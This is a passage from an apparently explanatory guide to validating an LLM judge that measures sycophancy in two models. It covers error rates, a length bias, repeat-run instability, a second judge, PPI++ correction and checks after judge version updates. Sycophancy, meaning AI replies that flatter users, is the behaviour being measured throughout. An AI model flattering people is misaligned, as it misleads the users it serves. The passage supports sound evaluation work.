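| Temperature | 1,000 new replies from each model at a second temperature | The flagged rate moves by more than 4 points and human labels show that the judge's errors changed |
| Second judge | All the same replies, graded by a judge from a fourth family | The two judges' corrected results point to different conclusions |

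The human labels take the most work. Of 300 replies, about 60 will be sycophantic and 240 honest. The margin of error for the difference between the two true negative rates is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 240 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 240) = 7.1 points

The 10-point difference in the example is larger than this, so the judge fails the test of equal errors. A sample of this size would detect such a difference about four times in five. With only 100 labelled replies from each model, she would miss it about two times in three and might wrongly conclude that the raw comparison was fair.

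Because of this failure, she can't use the raw comparison or apply the same correction to A and B. She can still use the judge, since J is 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B. She also checks how well length alone predicts the human labels, because Jianlin Chen and colleagues cite a label set that a length-only rule matched better than the judge did.

For the matched pairs, people first confirm that each edit did what it was meant to do. Suppose the judge keeps its label in 94 of the neutral pairs and changes it in 78 of the construct pairs, so it passes. The sample allows only a rough check, because a judge that kept 90 of 100 labels could have a true rate anywhere from 83% to 94%. Half of the construct pairs add praise and half delete a criticism, and the researcher reports the two halves separately.

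B often opens by thanking the user, so she adds thanks to 200 honest replies. She picks them by their human labels, not the judge's, so that random changes should go equally in both directions. Nine of the judge's labels change to "sycophantic" and five change the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 42% of the time, and the net shift is only 2 points, so the judge passes. It would have failed with a split of 16 to 4, because the net shift would have been 6 points and the probability about 1%.

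The length step finds the cause of the unequal errors. When she divides the honest replies into short and long ones, the judge's true negative rate is 0.90 on short replies and 0.65 on long ones, for both models. But only 20% of A's honest replies are long, compared with 60% of B's:

A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.85

B: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.75

The different mix of lengths accounts for the whole gap. This comparison is weak by itself because A has only 48 long honest replies, so the difference between the models has a margin of error of about 16 points. Long replies might also contain more sympathy, which the judge could be mistaking for flattery. The padded replies help distinguish the effect of length from that of sympathy. If 27 of the 100 verdicts change to "sycophantic" and 3 change the other way, the net shift of 24 points is close to the drop from 0.90 to 0.65, and length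 is the likely cause.

The judge has failed the length step. The researcher can rewrite its prompt and repeat the validation with fresh human labels, or keep the judge and correct for its errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that accounts for the error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of responses, such as short and long ones.

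The temperature step needs no human labels at first. With 1,000 replies at each setting, a change of more than about 4 percentage points in the flagged rate is unlikely to be chance. To find out whether the model's behaviour or the judge's errors changed, she would need about 300 new human labels on that model's replies. A stable rate is reassuring, though changes in behaviour and in errors could cancel out.

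She also has the judge grade 200 of the replies ten times each. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges differed about 40-fold in the share of items on which their verdict ever changed between runs. That share can only grow as runs are added, so she reports the number of runs with it. If many verdicts change, she uses the majority verdict from several runs and measures the error rates again for that procedure.

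Finally, the second judge grades everything, including the 600 replies with human labels, so she can calculate its error rates for each model too. She compares the two judges' corrected results, since their raw results could agree through shared errors, as they did in Fiedler's biology data. Both corrections rely on the same human labels, so any mistake in those labels will affect both corrected results.

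Applying PPI++ to each model separately would give an estimated difference between A and B of about zero, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The researcher can rule out a difference of 10 points but not one of 3. She also reports the raw rates of 30% and 38%, along with the error rates and J for each model, so that readers can see how much the correction changed the estimate.

### Why does a new judge version need a new check?

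These results apply to one judge configuration. If the developer updates the judge and the new version has a true negative rate of 0.92 for both models, the observed rate falls to 24.4% for each. Compared with the old figures, B would seem to have become much less sycophantic, although only the judge has changed.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Zongyou Yang, Yinghan Hou and Xiaokun Yang tested whether newer or larger judges are reliably better. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled or reference-labelled judgments. Of 18 steps from one judge to the next, only two brought a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. None of the MiniMax updates made a significant difference to accuracy. The newest, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed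 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

Two versions of a judge can be similarly accurate but wrong about different responses, so similar accuracy doesn't make them interchangeable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient from version 3.5 to 3.6. Gemma seemed stricter on one set of proposals after its update, but the change was small and uncertain on a larger set.

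The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was the most harmful. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the problem. The same version could still tell good work from bad on code reviews, so a judge has to be checked on the task it will grade.

Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 judge calls before adopting a new version, with a different response to each kind of change:

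- If the scores have all moved up or down but the order is the same, recalibrate them.
- If the order has changed by more than repeated runs of one version would explain, grade the old responses again with the new judge.
- If the judge now gives nearly everything the same score, don't use it.

The trial has to look at individual responses because averages can hide changes in ranking. The Qwen update mainly shifted the scores, but 37% of the responses in the top 30% were still different afterward. Some of that turnover was probably random, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6.

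The code around the judge can change the results too. In one experiment by Zongyou Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, and the measured accuracy of one pair rose by 32 points between the first round and the last. But the program counted any unreadable answer from a judge in the first round as a vote for response A and did not record how often this happened. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from more answers being readable in the last round. Researchers should save the judge's raw output and report how many answers the code failed to read.

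Revalidating the sycophancy judge after an update takes less work than the original study, because the new version can grade the same 600 human-labelled replies. The researcher then recalculates the error rates for each model and repeats the automatic tests. If she used those labels to revise the new judge's prompt, she needs fresh ones for the final check. Replies from a new subject model still need their own human labels.
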